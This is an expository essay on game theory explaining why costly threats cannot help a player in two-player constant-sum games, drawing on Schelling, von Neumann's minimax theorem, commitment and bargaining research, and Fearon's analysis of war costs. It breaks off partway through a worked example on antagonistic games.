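# Threats in Two-Player Constant-Sum Games, and Coalitions Among Three or More Players

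## Constant-sum games and what counts as a threat

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. In chess, for example, the winner gets one point, or each player gets half a point for a draw. When only two people play such a game, neither can gain anything by threatening the other. Whatever hurts one player helps the other by the same amount, so a player who can do harm does it rather than holding it back as a threat. With three or more players, threats can be useful. Two weaker players can combine against a stronger one even though the total is fixed, and players who can help each other can also threaten to stop helping.

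The claim took this form in a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. One participant had described two managers fighting over rank in a company and called their contest both zero-sum and a matter of dominance and threats. Others objected that a contest cannot be both, because in a true zero-sum game a player who can hurt the opponent does so. The first participant replied that a company has more than two people. If the two managers ruin each other's reputations, their colleagues rise above them, and if they form an alliance, they gain at their colleagues' expense. The critics agreed that this changes the answer and explained that game theorists often mean only two-player games when they talk about zero-sum games.

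The idea is much older than that exchange. The economist Schelling (1960) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that threats and promises are "of no consequence in the accepted theory of zero-sum games". Whether he and the forum's critics were right depends on what "constant-sum" and "threat" mean, and the everyday usage of both terms is misleading.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in the technical sense consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation that could come up. Schelling distinguishes games of strategy from games of skill or chance by the fact that each player's best course of action depends on what the others do.

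A player who follows a single plan for certain is using a pure strategy. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which chooses a plan at random, for instance by tossing a coin between two. Mixing matters most in games where a predictable player loses.

Payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent how much a player wants each outcome, everything considered. They also represent the player's attitude to risk, so the player prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher expected payoff. Money, votes and territory are not payoffs in this sense, though a player may care about them.

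A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, Demski uses the game of matching pennies to show how this affects the phrase "constant sum". Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. Alice wins if they say the same thing, and Bob wins if they differ. Here are four ways of writing the payoffs.

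| Version | Calls match (Alice, Bob) | Calls differ (Alice, Bob) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | always 1 |
| Subtract ½ from both players | ½, −½ | −½, ½ | always 0 |
| Subtract 1 from Alice only | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | always 0 |
| Multiply Alice's original payoffs by 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 or 1 |

All four versions are the same game. If Alice's payoff U is replaced by aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b, her expected payoff from each strategy changes from E[U] to aE[U] + b, so whichever strategy was best for her before is still best. In the example, suppose Bob says "heads" with probability q. In the original version, Alice expects q from saying "heads" and 1 − q from saying "tails". In the last version, she expects 100q and 100(1 − q). In both, she prefers "heads" exactly when q is more than ½. Bob's preferences have not changed either, so each version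 has the same single equilibrium, in which both players choose by tossing a fair coin.

Nothing in the mathematics makes a payoff of zero mean "nothing happened". The third version looks unfair because reading zero that way makes it seem that Alice can lose but never win.

The last version is more awkward, because its payoffs do not even have a constant sum. Demski concludes that adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense until somebody has decided how to compare the two. What does survive every rescaling is a geometrical fact. Plot each outcome as a point, with Alice's payoff along one axis and Bob's along the other, and in all four versions the points lie on a straight line that slopes downward. In symbols, there are positive numbers a and b and a number c such that

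a·u(Alice) + b·u(Bob) = c

in every outcome. For the last version of matching pennies the equation is u(Alice)/100 + u(Bob) = 1. Any two-player game that satisfies an equation of this kind becomes literally constant-sum after a suitable change of units, so it makes sense to count all such games as constant-sum.

Schelling used the same picture sixty years ago. He drew games of pure conflict as points on a falling line, and added in a footnote that the line has to be straight if the players can use chance. If the line isn't straight, players who disagree about every pair of outcomes can still have a common interest, and so something to bargain over. For example, if three outcomes are worth (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0) to the two players, they have opposite preferences between any two of them. But a coin toss between (0, 4) and (4, 0) is worth 2 to each player, so both would rather have (3, 3)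 than the coin toss.

Whether a game is constant-sum depends on the players' utilities, not on whether they create resources or only move them around. Theft and elections are often not zero-sum in utilities, though people call them zero-sum because theft moves property and an election moves power. For example, two candidates competing for one presidency may both prefer a quiet campaign to one that leaves the country ungovernable. Demski suggests naming the fixed quantity, as in "zero-sum in political power", so that people don't apply theorems about zero-sum games to elections.

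The labels "positive-sum" and "negative-sum" run into a similar problem, because they depend on a baseline. In an example from the discussion under Demski's post, two people arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum if they would otherwise have had to split the bar, positive-sum if there would otherwise have been no bar, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have had one. The arm-wrestling and the reasons for pulling hard are the same in all three cases. Strategy depends on whether the players can change the total, not on its sign.

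### The minimax theorem and the value of a game

A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, write E(p, q) for player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy p and player 2 uses q. Player 1 can work out the worst that could happen for each p, and then choose the p whose worst case is least bad. The result is its security level:

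max over p of [ min over q of E(p, q) ].

Player 2 can approach the same number from the other side. For each q, it works out the most that player 1 could get, and it then picks the q that makes this maximum as small as possible:

min over q of [ max over p of E(p, q) ].

The most that player 1 can guarantee itself is never larger than the least that player 2 can hold it to. If both players must use pure strategies, the first quantity can be strictly smaller than the second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal in any two-player constant-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, provided both players may randomise. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game, v. If the payoffs always add up to c, player 2 can guarantee itself c − v.

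Matching pennies shows why the theorem needs mixed strategies. In the original version, if Alice must choose one call, she can guarantee herself only 0, because Bob might make the opposite call. If Bob must choose one call, he can't guarantee that Alice gets less than 1. Now suppose Alice says "heads" with probability p. She expects p if Bob says "heads" and 1 − p if he says "tails". The smaller of these is largest at p = ½, where both equal ½. Bob can hold her to ½ in the same way, so the value is ½. Multiplying her payoffs by 100 raises her security level to 50. Subtracting ½ from her original payoffs instead moves the value to 0, and subtracting 1 moves it to −½, which is another reason not to judge fairness by the sign of a payoff.

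Alice's guarantee holds even if Bob knows her mixed strategy in advance, and Schelling's remark about threats depends on this. He argues that the relation a threat or promise sets up between two players must disadvantage one of them unless it is harmless, and that this player can escape it by switching to the minimax strategy. In a constant-sum game with three or more players, each player still has a security level, but these levels may add up to less than the total, and the players can negotiate over the difference.

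### Four meanings of "threat"

Schelling defines a threat narrowly, as a declaration that one will respond to some move by the other party with an action one would plainly rather not take when the moment comes. His examples include massive retaliation against a small encroachment, a driver's threat to ram a car that will not give way, and a union's threat to call an expensive strike over a few cents an hour. In each case, the threatener makes the declaration so that the action will be unnecessary. The claim that two-player constant-sum games have no threats is about threats of this kind, which can be called "costly threats".

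A small game of Schelling's shows how they work. Column moves first and picks I or II. Row sees the choice and then picks i or ii. Each payoff pair lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row picks ii** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without threats, Column picks I, Row replies with i to get 1 rather than 0, and Column gets 2. Now suppose Row announces beforehand that it will answer I with ii, and II with i. If Column believes this, it faces a choice between 0 and 1, so it picks II, and Row gets 2 instead of 1. The threat is hard to believe, because if Column picks I anyway, Row's best reply is still i, and both players know it. Row therefore has to commit itself in some way that Column can see, for example by staking its reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or giving the decision to an agent who earns a fee for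 carrying out the punishment.

How much the punishment would hurt Row does not matter much here. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me", and Schelling disagreed. Even if playing ii lost Row a hundred points instead of one, a Column that believed the threat would still pick II, and Row would never have to play ii. The size of the loss matters when it makes the threat hard to believe, or when there is some chance that Column will make a mistake.

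In this game the payoffs add up to 3 if Row plays i and to 0 if Row plays ii. The punishment destroys something both players want, which no action can do in a two-player constant-sum game.

Often, though, a speaker only says what it would do regardless. Schelling prefers to call this a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. The boundary isn't always sharp, because someone who announces an irreversible commitment they have already made is describing their real incentives. Warnings can benefit both sides when they prevent an outcome that neither wants. A two-player constant-sum game has no such outcomes. A player can still give a truthful warning, but if the opponent uses it to find a better move, the player loses as much as the opponent gains,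 so the player has no reason to give one.

Chess players use "threat" in another sense, to mean a move that prepares a stronger one, such as taking the queen or giving checkmate. A good tactic makes more threats than the opponent can answer at once. Chess is a two-player constant-sum game and is full of these threats. They are credible without any commitment, because the player who makes them gains by carrying them out if the opponent overlooks the danger. This is true even when carrying out the threat requires a sacrifice. A player who gives up a rook to force mate loses material, but the payoff is the result of the game. Two-player constant-sum games have no threats that would hurt the player carrying them out, but players still do each other as much harm as they can. They do so because one player's loss is the other's gain, rather than to use the prospect of harm as leverage.

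The remaining sense comes from the theory of bargaining. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier work on bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. It introduced a two-stage game that Abreu and Pearce take up in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015). Each player first commits to a strategy that it will use if the talks fail, and then the players bargain. A player making such a disagreement threat insists only on some efficient agreement, and uses the threat to shift the starting point of the bargaining. As Schelling points out, the player does not insist on one particular outcome, which distinguishes this kind of threat from Schelling's.

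Disagreement threats exist in two-player constant-sum games, but they don't change the result. All the outcomes lie on one downward-sloping line, so no agreement can leave both players better off than they would be without one. Each player's best disagreement threat is its minimax strategy, and bargaining ends at the value of the game, just as optimal play without bargaining would.

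## Why threats fail when there are only two players

### A threat that works

In the game between Row and Column, the payoffs (Row, Column) are (1, 2) at i,I, (2, 1) at i,II, and (0, 0) whenever Row picks ii. Row raises its payoff from 1 to 2 by threatening to play ii unless Column picks II.

Row cannot get the extra point simply by moving first. If it committed unconditionally to i, Column would pick I and Row would get 1. If it committed to ii, it would get 0. Moving first is therefore worth 1 to Row, the same as moving second and responding freely.

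A threat is a commitment about how a player will make the second move. By Schelling's test, it is worthwhile only if it gives the player a higher payoff than either moving first or moving second without a commitment. The threatener must also get the other player to move first, or at least to promise a move in advance. Row's threat passes the payoff test because it gives Row 2 instead of 1. Column has no use for a threat because it gets its highest payoff, 2, whether it moves first or second. Schelling points out that in a game with two choices on each side, at most one player can gain from making a threat.

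Row also has to make the commitment real. Schelling treats a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of the player's own payoffs. Suppose Row hands over a deposit worth 2 points, which it will lose if it ever answers I with i. Its payoff at i,I falls from 1 to −1, so if Column picks I, Row now prefers ii. Column can see this and picks II. Row keeps its deposit and gets 2, a point more than it would have without the commitment, even though the deposit only lowered one of its payoffs. Any deposit larger than 1 would have worked.

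Some threats work only when the player adds a promise. Schelling gives this example, again with Row's payoff first and Column moving first:

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks i** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row picks ii** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If Row responds freely, it answers I with i and II with ii, so Column picks I and gets 5, while Row gets 2. Threatening to answer I with ii doesn't help by itself, because Column would still rather have 1 than the 0 it expects from II. Row must also promise to answer II with i, even though that gives Row one point less than ii would. Column then picks II, because it gets 4 instead of 1, and Row also gets 4.

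According to Schelling, a player with unlimited powers of commitment can at best secure its favourite outcome among those that give the other player at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the threatener can hold that player to. In the game just described, Row can hold Column to 1. That rules out the outcome worth 5 to Row, where Column gets 0, and leaves the one worth 4. In the original example, Row can hold Column to 0, so Row can get its favourite outcome.

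Both threats depend on Row being able to push Column's payoff below what Column gets when Row responds freely, from 5 to 1 in one game and from 2 to 0 in the other. This isn't possible in a two-player constant-sum game, because a player who maximizes its own payoff is already minimizing the other player's.

### The proof

Suppose player 2 moves first and chooses b, and player 1 sees b and answers with a. Player 1's payoff is u(a, b). The two payoffs add up to a constant c, so player 2 gets c − u(a, b). A conditional commitment by player 1 is a rule f that gives a response f(b) to every possible move b. The rule can contain threats, promises or both.

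Suppose player 1 commits to f and player 2 believes it. Player 2 chooses the b that makes c − u(f(b), b) as large as possible. The same b makes u(f(b), b) as small as possible, so player 1 gets

min over b of u(f(b), b).

For each b, the response f(b) can't pay player 1 more than its best response to b would. In symbols, u(f(b), b) ≤ max over a of u(a, b). Since this holds for every b, it also holds for the smallest value on each side:

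min over b of u(f(b), b) ≤ min over b of [ max over a of u(a, b) ].

The right-hand side is what player 1 gets by waiting and then choosing its best response. No commitment can give player 1 more, so in a two-player constant-sum game no threat passes Schelling's test. Random responses don't change this, because an average of several payoffs can't be larger than the largest of them.

The proof uses the constant sum in only one step, where player 2's best move is taken to be the worst one for player 1. That step fails in the Row-Column example. Under Row's threat, Row would get 0 if Column picked I and 2 if Column picked II. Column picks II because it gives Column the higher payoff, even though I would be worse for Row. Row therefore gets 2 instead of the 1 it could get by responding freely.

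If player 1 chooses any response other than its best one, player 2 does at least as well as it would against the best one. Player 1 therefore can't make player 2 worse off by committing to a response in advance.

The players might also compete to commit first, or make commitments meant to block each other's threats. Schelling handles such manoeuvres by rewriting the game as a larger one in which each player chooses a complete plan once and for all. He takes a game with two choices on each side, lets Row commit itself before Column moves, and gets a table with twelve rows and eight columns. For a three-by-three game in which both players have chances to commit, he reports more than a googol (10^100) columns. Nobody could search such a table for a clever threat. But if the original game is constant-sum, so is the larger one, ignoring any penalties for breaking one's own commitments. The larger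 game therefore has a value, and neither player can use threats to get more than its share of that value against good play.

### When the punishment is a gift

The numerical example below illustrates the proof. Each number is Row's payoff, and Column's payoff is its negative.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 |

If Column moves first and Row responds freely, Row answers column 1 with row 1 and gets 3, and answers column 2 with row 2 and gets 2. Column would rather lose 2 than 3, so it picks column 2 and Row gets 2.

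Row would like Column to pick column 1. Copying the tactic from the earlier example, it might threaten to answer column 2 with row 1 instead of row 2. But this "punishment" means that Column loses only 1 by picking column 2. Column is glad to accept it, and Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Row has only four plans that don't involve chance, and here is how each of them turns out:

| Row's answer to column 1 | Row's answer to column 2 | Column picks | Row gets |
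|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Row 2 | Column 2 | 2 |
| Row 1 | Row 1 | Column 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | Row 2 | Column 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | Row 1 | Column 1 | 0 |

The first plan consists of best responses, and no other plan gives Row as high a payoff. Under the last two plans, Column picks column 1, but only because Row has promised to answer with row 2, which removes everything that made column 1 attractive to Row. A deposit or a binding contract would make any of these plans believable but would not raise Row's payoff from it. In the Row-Column example, Row's difficulty was getting Column to believe the threat, whereas here Row is worse off if Column believes it.

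### Announcing a move first

Schelling's test also compares a threat with moving first. In a constant-sum game, announcing a pure strategy first is never an advantage. If player 1 announces first, it gets the most it can guarantee itself with a pure strategy. If player 2 announces first, player 1 gets the least that player 2 can hold it to with a pure strategy. The first payoff can't be larger than the second, because for any pure strategies a and b, player 1's payoff u(a, b) is at least the worst that a can yield and at most what player 1's best reply to b would yield.

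In the numerical example, Row gets 1 if it has to announce a row first, and 2 if Column has to announce a column first. Suppose instead that they choose at the same time, and that Row plays row 1 with probability p. Row's expected payoff is 3p against column 1 and 2 − p against column 2. These are equal when p is ½, and Row then averages 1.5 whatever Column does. Column can hold Row to that average by playing column 1 a quarter of the time, so the value of the game is 1.5. This is half a point more than Row gets by announcing first, and half a point less than it gets when Column announces first.

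Moving first can pay well in other games. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives an example in which player 1 chooses between Up and Down and player 2 between Left and Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, player 1 plays Up, because Up pays it more whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore plays Left, and each gets 1. If player 1 can visibly commit to Down, player 2 switches to Right and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 does even better by committing to play Down with a probability just over one half. Right is still player 2's best reply, and player 1 gets almost 2.5 on average.

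This second kind of commitment, to a mixed strategy, neither helps nor hurts a player in a constant-sum game. Conitzer notes that the best mixed strategy to commit to in such a game is the one that guarantees the player its security level. Row can tell Column that it will toss a fair coin and still get 1.5.

Promising money doesn't help either. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) considers matching pennies with payoffs of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, where player 1 must announce a single call but may also promise payments that depend on the outcome. She gets at most −1, whereas tossing a coin would give her 0 on average. The payments only move utility between the players, so the game is still zero-sum and player 2 still makes the opposite call.

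Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used such announcements to work out what rational play should mean. In their "minorant" game, player 1 chooses a mixed strategy first, and player 2 sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In the "majorant" game, the order is reversed. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) points out that this approach does not separate three ways of thinking about a game: preparing for the worst, choosing the best reply to an opponent who is doing the same, and committing first while the other player responds. In a two-player zero-sum game, all three give the same payoff.

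In the Traveler's Dilemma, which Leonardos and Melolidakis also analyse, a player can gain by committing to a strategy first. Two travellers each claim compensation for lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, adding a small bonus for whoever made it and deducting a small penalty from the other. Each wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. That equilibrium pays no more than a traveller could guarantee alone. If one traveller can commit first to the right mixed strategy, both do much better. Commitment helps because both travellers prefer high claims to low ones, a kind of shared preference that players in a constant-sum game don't have.

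### Incredible threats in longer games

In a game with many moves, a player could commit to a whole plan of conditional responses. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) studies this in game trees where the players take turns and see all earlier moves. One player, the leader, commits to a plan for the entire tree, and the follower then chooses its best reply.

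The leader's security level is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee itself. We can find it by working backwards from the ends of the tree, where each end point's value is the leader's payoff there. A point where the leader moves has the largest value among the next points, and a point where the follower moves has the smallest. The value at the start of the tree is the security level. Chen and colleagues show that in a zero-sum tree, the best commitment gives the leader exactly this value, even if the leader can randomise.

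In a zero-sum game tree, working backward from the end gives the leader's value and a plan for the follower that holds the leader to that value, whatever the leader does. After hearing the leader's commitment, the follower will choose that plan or one that is better for itself and therefore worse for the leader, so commitment can't get the leader more than this value. Commitment can help the leader in a tree that is not zero-sum. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the leader gets 2 from its best pure commitment and 2.8 from a randomised one.

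Their paper also covers the case where the follower can lie about its payoffs. A follower can protect itself by pretending, in parts of the tree, that its payoffs are the exact opposite of the leader's. The leader then has no reason to expect any gain from committing itself there. The same lie defeats Row's threat in the Row-Column example. Suppose Column convinces Row that Column cares only about making Row do badly. Row now expects its threat to backfire, because a purely hostile Column would pick I to make Row carry it out. Row's best strategy against such an opponent is to answer every move with i. Column then picks I and gets 2, the same result as if Row could not make threats.

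Even when players cannot commit, a game tree can have equilibria that rely on threats, though these threats have the credibility problem that Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces to Schelling. In one equilibrium of the Row-Column example, Column picks I and Row answers with i. In another, Row plans to answer I with ii, so Column picks II. Row would not want to carry out this plan if Column picked I. But since Column never does, Row has no reason to change the plan, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium allows it. Row gets 1 in the first equilibrium and 2 in the second, so Row's payoff depends on whether Column believes the threat.

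In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. Let (a, b) and (a′, b′) be two equilibria, where the letters now stand for complete strategies, including mixed ones. In the first equilibrium, player 1 can't gain by switching to a′, so u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b). In the second, player 2 can't gain by switching to b, so u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′). Together, these give u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b′). The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

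Constant-sum games can have equilibria with incredible responses, but these don't change what either player gets. In the numerical example with Column moving first, Row could plan to answer column 1 with row 1 only two thirds of the time, even though row 1 is its better answer. Column would then expect to lose 2 from either column, so column 2 is still a best reply and Row still gets 2. This incredible response has to be milder than the one Row would actually choose, because the one Row would choose is the harshest available for Column. If Row planned to play row 1 any less often, Column would switch to column 1 and Row would get less than 2.

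### Repeated play

Players who meet repeatedly can often make threats credible without deposits or contracts. Myerson illustrates this with two small games. The first is a prisoners' dilemma. Each player gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so in a single round both are aggressive. Playing twice doesn't change this. Both players will be aggressive in the last round whatever happened in the first, so neither can credibly promise to reward friendliness in the first.

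Now suppose the second round is a different game, with payoffs of 50 each if both players are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. A lone aggressor gets 40 and the other player gets 0. This game has a good equilibrium, in which both are friendly, and a bad one, in which both are aggressive. The players can agree to play the good one if both were friendly in the first round, and the bad one otherwise. A player who is aggressive in the first round then gains 20 in that round but loses 30 in the second. The threat is credible because, once both players expect the bad equilibrium, neither can do better by being friendly.

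The same logic supports cooperation in an endlessly repeated prisoners' dilemma, provided each player gives the next round more than two thirds of the weight of the present one. Game theorists call the general versions of this result folk theorems. In each, the threat is to switch from an equilibrium that is good for a player to one that is worse for that player.

Players in a repeated constant-sum game can't punish each other by switching to a worse equilibrium, because there isn't one. Suppose each round has value v to player 1, and both players give future rounds the same weight. Whatever has happened so far, player 1 can use its minimax strategy in every remaining round and expect at least v each time. Player 2 can use its own minimax strategy to keep player 1's expected payoff to at most v. So player 1 averages exactly v in every equilibrium.

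In the numerical example with simultaneous choices, Column might threaten to punish Row in every later round if Row plays row 1 now. But the worst Column can do is hold Row to an average of 1.5, which Row was going to get anyway. Promises of future rewards also fail, because Column would be offering to accept less than it can guarantee itself. With nothing at stake in the future, neither player has a reason to pass up a gain in the present, so in equilibrium they treat each round as if it were the only one.

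### Why secrecy is more useful than announcement

A threat works only if the other player knows about it, and the same is true of the other forms of commitment that help in games like Conitzer's. But in a two-player constant-sum game, a player has more reason to hide what it is about to do. Schelling sees this as one of the sharpest contrasts between games of pure conflict, where the important thing is "not being found out", and games with some common interest, where a player often gains by making its behaviour predictable.

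In the numerical example, each player's result depends on keeping its choices secret. Row tosses a fair coin to choose between its two rows, and expects 1.5. It can safely announce that it is using a coin. But if Column sees how the coin lands, it will answer row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1, so Row gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, averaging 0.5. If Row learns of the leak, it should always play row 1, which guarantees it 1. If instead Column is playing column 1 a quarter of the time and Row can secretly see each choice, Row gets 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, averaging 2.25.

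A player in pure conflict may want its opponent to feel certain about what it will do, but only if the opponent is wrong. If Column were sure that Row would play row 2 and therefore picked column 1, Row could play row 1 and get 3. But a player making a threat that would hurt it to carry out needs its opponent to be right about what it will do. Row's threat in the Row-Column example succeeds only if Column correctly understands what Row has committed itself to do.

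For the same reason, the players in a constant-sum game can't both benefit from communicating. Schelling observes that at least one of them would have a motive to cut off communication. In games with common interests, a player can also gain by being unreachable to threats. If Column can't receive messages and Row knows it, Row gains nothing by threatening, and Column keeps its 2 points. Schelling finds no counterpart to this protection in zero-sum games, where there is no useful threat to avoid.

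In pure conflict, a player uses chance to conceal a move, whereas a player making a threat can use it to adjust the threat's size. Suppose Row announces that it will answer I with ii only with probability r. Column then expects 2(1 − r) from I and 1 from II, so it will pick II if r is above one half. This smaller threat helps if Column might pick I anyway, perhaps because it never got the message. Let P be the probability of that. If Row threatens to answer I with ii for certain, it expects 2(1 − P), which beats the 1 it gets without a threat only if P is less than one half. With r just above one half, Row expects about 2 − 1.5P, so the threat is worth making as long as P is less than about two thirds.

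Real conflicts often call for both openness and concealment. Schelling mentions a country fighting a limited war. It may want the enemy to understand the limits it is observing, but it sends out its aircraft at random times within those limits. The two aims are sometimes incompatible. A country may have to demonstrate a new weapon to convince an enemy that the weapon can break through its defences, but the demonstration helps the enemy prepare.

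## When a two-player conflict is not really constant-sum

The proof that threats fail applies only if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, both players understand the game, and neither has anything at stake outside it. Many conflicts between two people, companies or countries violate at least one of these conditions, so threats can work in them.

### The cost of fighting

Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 100. If they can't agree, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting costs each of them 10, whoever wins, so a fight is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. For now, assume they care only about how much they receive on average.

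Alice's and Bob's payoffs add up to 100 if they agree but only 80 if they fight, so this isn't a constant-sum game. If Alice commits to fighting unless she gets 59, Bob agrees, because he gets 41 by agreeing and only 40 by fighting. The threat works for any demand below 60 and fails for any demand above it. Carrying it out would also hurt Alice, because if Bob refused and offered an even split, she would get 50 by accepting but only 40 by fighting.

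If fighting were free, Alice would expect 50 from it. Her commitment gets her almost 10 more, and this gain comes from Bob's cost of fighting, not her own. In general, let the prize be 1, let p be Alice's chance of winning, and let a and b be Alice's and Bob's costs as fractions of the prize. Bob will accept any agreement that leaves him more than the 1 − p − b he expects from a fight, so Alice can demand anything up to p + b. She would expect p from a free fight, so her threat is worth at most b. The table shows the limits for several costs when p is one half and the prize is 100.

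| Alice's cost | Bob's cost | Limit on Alice's demand | Limit on Bob's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 1 | 51 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the third row, Bob loses nothing by fighting, so Alice can't extract anything from him, but he can still extract 10 from her. In the last row, every outcome adds up to 100, so the game is constant-sum and neither player gains from a threat.

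In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) uses the same arithmetic with $100 at stake and a cost of $20 to each side. Each side expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what the sides are fighting over, so two states with little to gain from defeating each other have high costs even if a war would do little damage.

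The result doesn't necessarily change if the prize can't be divided. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for it and get 50 each on average instead of 40. With a weighted coin, Alice could demand almost a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts instead of fighting over them.

The more a fight would cost the target, the more a threat can extract, so a player may want fighting to be more destructive. Schelling describes how the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss ways of keeping a war limited, because the United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it expected the war to stay limited. In the example, if Bob's cost of fighting rose from 10 to 30, Alice could demand almost 80. But if her own cost also rose to 30, Bob could demand almost 80 from her. If both committed to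 demands above 50, they would fight and expect only 20 each.

### Money and risk

Two players can share an interest in avoiding a fight over a fixed sum of money, even if fighting uses up none of it, because the payoffs in a game are utilities rather than money. Suppose Alice and Bob can either fight over 100 or split it evenly. Both dislike risk, and each values an amount x at √x. An even chance of winning 100 is worth ½ × 10 = 5 to each of them, the same as receiving 25 for certain. An even split is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each. Both would rather split the money than fight for it, although each receives 50 on average either way.

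Alice can now demand almost 75 by committing to fight. Bob's dislike of risk lowers the value of fighting to him by 25, just as damage from the fight could. If Alice didn't mind risk, Bob could not push her below 50, but she could still demand almost 75 from him. Fearon makes the same point about war, where two risk-averse sides prefer some agreements to fighting even if fighting does no damage.

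This matters more when the stakes are large compared with what the players already own. In the discussion under *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, one commenter suggests that someone whose utility is the logarithm of their money will treat small gains almost as if only the average mattered. Suppose Alice and Bob have such utilities and fight over £100. If each already has £100, an even chance of winning the £100 is worth about as much to them as a certain £41.42, so Alice's threat can get her up to £8.58 more than half. If each already has £10,000, the threat can get her only about 12 pence more than half, so a contest over a small sum between two rich people is very nearly constant-sum.

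### When opposed preferences are enough

Alice and Bob rank the possible divisions of the money in opposite orders, and their common interest appears only when they compare a division with a gamble.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove a general result about when opposed preferences make a game constant-sum. They call a game adversarial if, for any two combinations of strategies, player 1 likes the first at least as much as the second exactly when player 2 likes the second at least as much as the first. Their theorem has two conditions:

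- Each player can use any mixture of the strategies available to it.
- If the other player's strategy stays the same, the payoff from a mixture is the average of the payoffs from its parts.

Under these conditions, a game is adversarial if and only if rescaling one player's payoffs can make it zero-sum. The theorem covers ordinary games with mixed strategies and games with infinitely many possible moves, such as any number between 0 and 1.

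Game theorists had relied on this claim since the 1950s. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no proof of it, so they gave two for games with finitely many pure strategies. One proof starts by rescaling player 1's payoffs and player 2's losses so that the smallest of each is 0 and the largest is 1. Because the players' preferences are opposed, player 2 loses the most at player 1's best outcome and the least at player 1's worst, so the two scales agree at both ends.

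Suppose player 1's payoff and player 2's loss differ at some outcome between player 1's worst and best. Take the outcome where they differ most, and say that the payoff there is 0.5 and the loss is 0.7. The players can gradually shift their strategies from those that produce player 1's worst outcome to those that produce player 1's best. At some point, player 1 expects exactly 0.5. Since preferences are opposed over mixtures too, player 2 must then expect to lose 0.7, so the average difference in this mixture is 0.2. But no outcome has a difference larger than 0.2, and the mixture sometimes produces player 1's best outcome, where the difference is zero. The average must therefore be below 0.2, which is a contradiction.

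Khan and colleagues derive the general theorem from a result that Fishburn and Roberts published in 1978. In an adversarial game, player 2's payoffs rank all combinations of strategies in the same order as the negatives of player 1's payoffs. Fishburn and Roberts had shown that if two sets of payoffs give the same ranking and both average over mixed strategies, they can differ only in their zero point and unit.

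Two players who can randomise are in a constant-sum game when they rank every pair of strategy combinations in opposite orders. The Row-Column example fails this condition because both players prefer (1, 2) to (0, 0). A shared preference like this makes it possible, but not certain, that someone will profit from a threat. Column, for instance, never gains by threatening Row.

If the players' preferences are opposed only over pure strategies, threats can matter again. Anderson (1976), in *Antagonistic Games*, noticed this while working on the mathematics of defence. Analysts often measured the result of a battle by the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so that if Blue's payoff was 10, Red's was 1/10. Of any two single outcomes, the one that is better for Blue is then worse for Red. The table gives Blue's payoffs in one of his examples, and Red's are the reciprocals.

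| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Red 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue 1** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Blue 2** | 1/2 | 10 | 1/100 |
| **Blue 3** | 1/2 | 1/10 | 10 |

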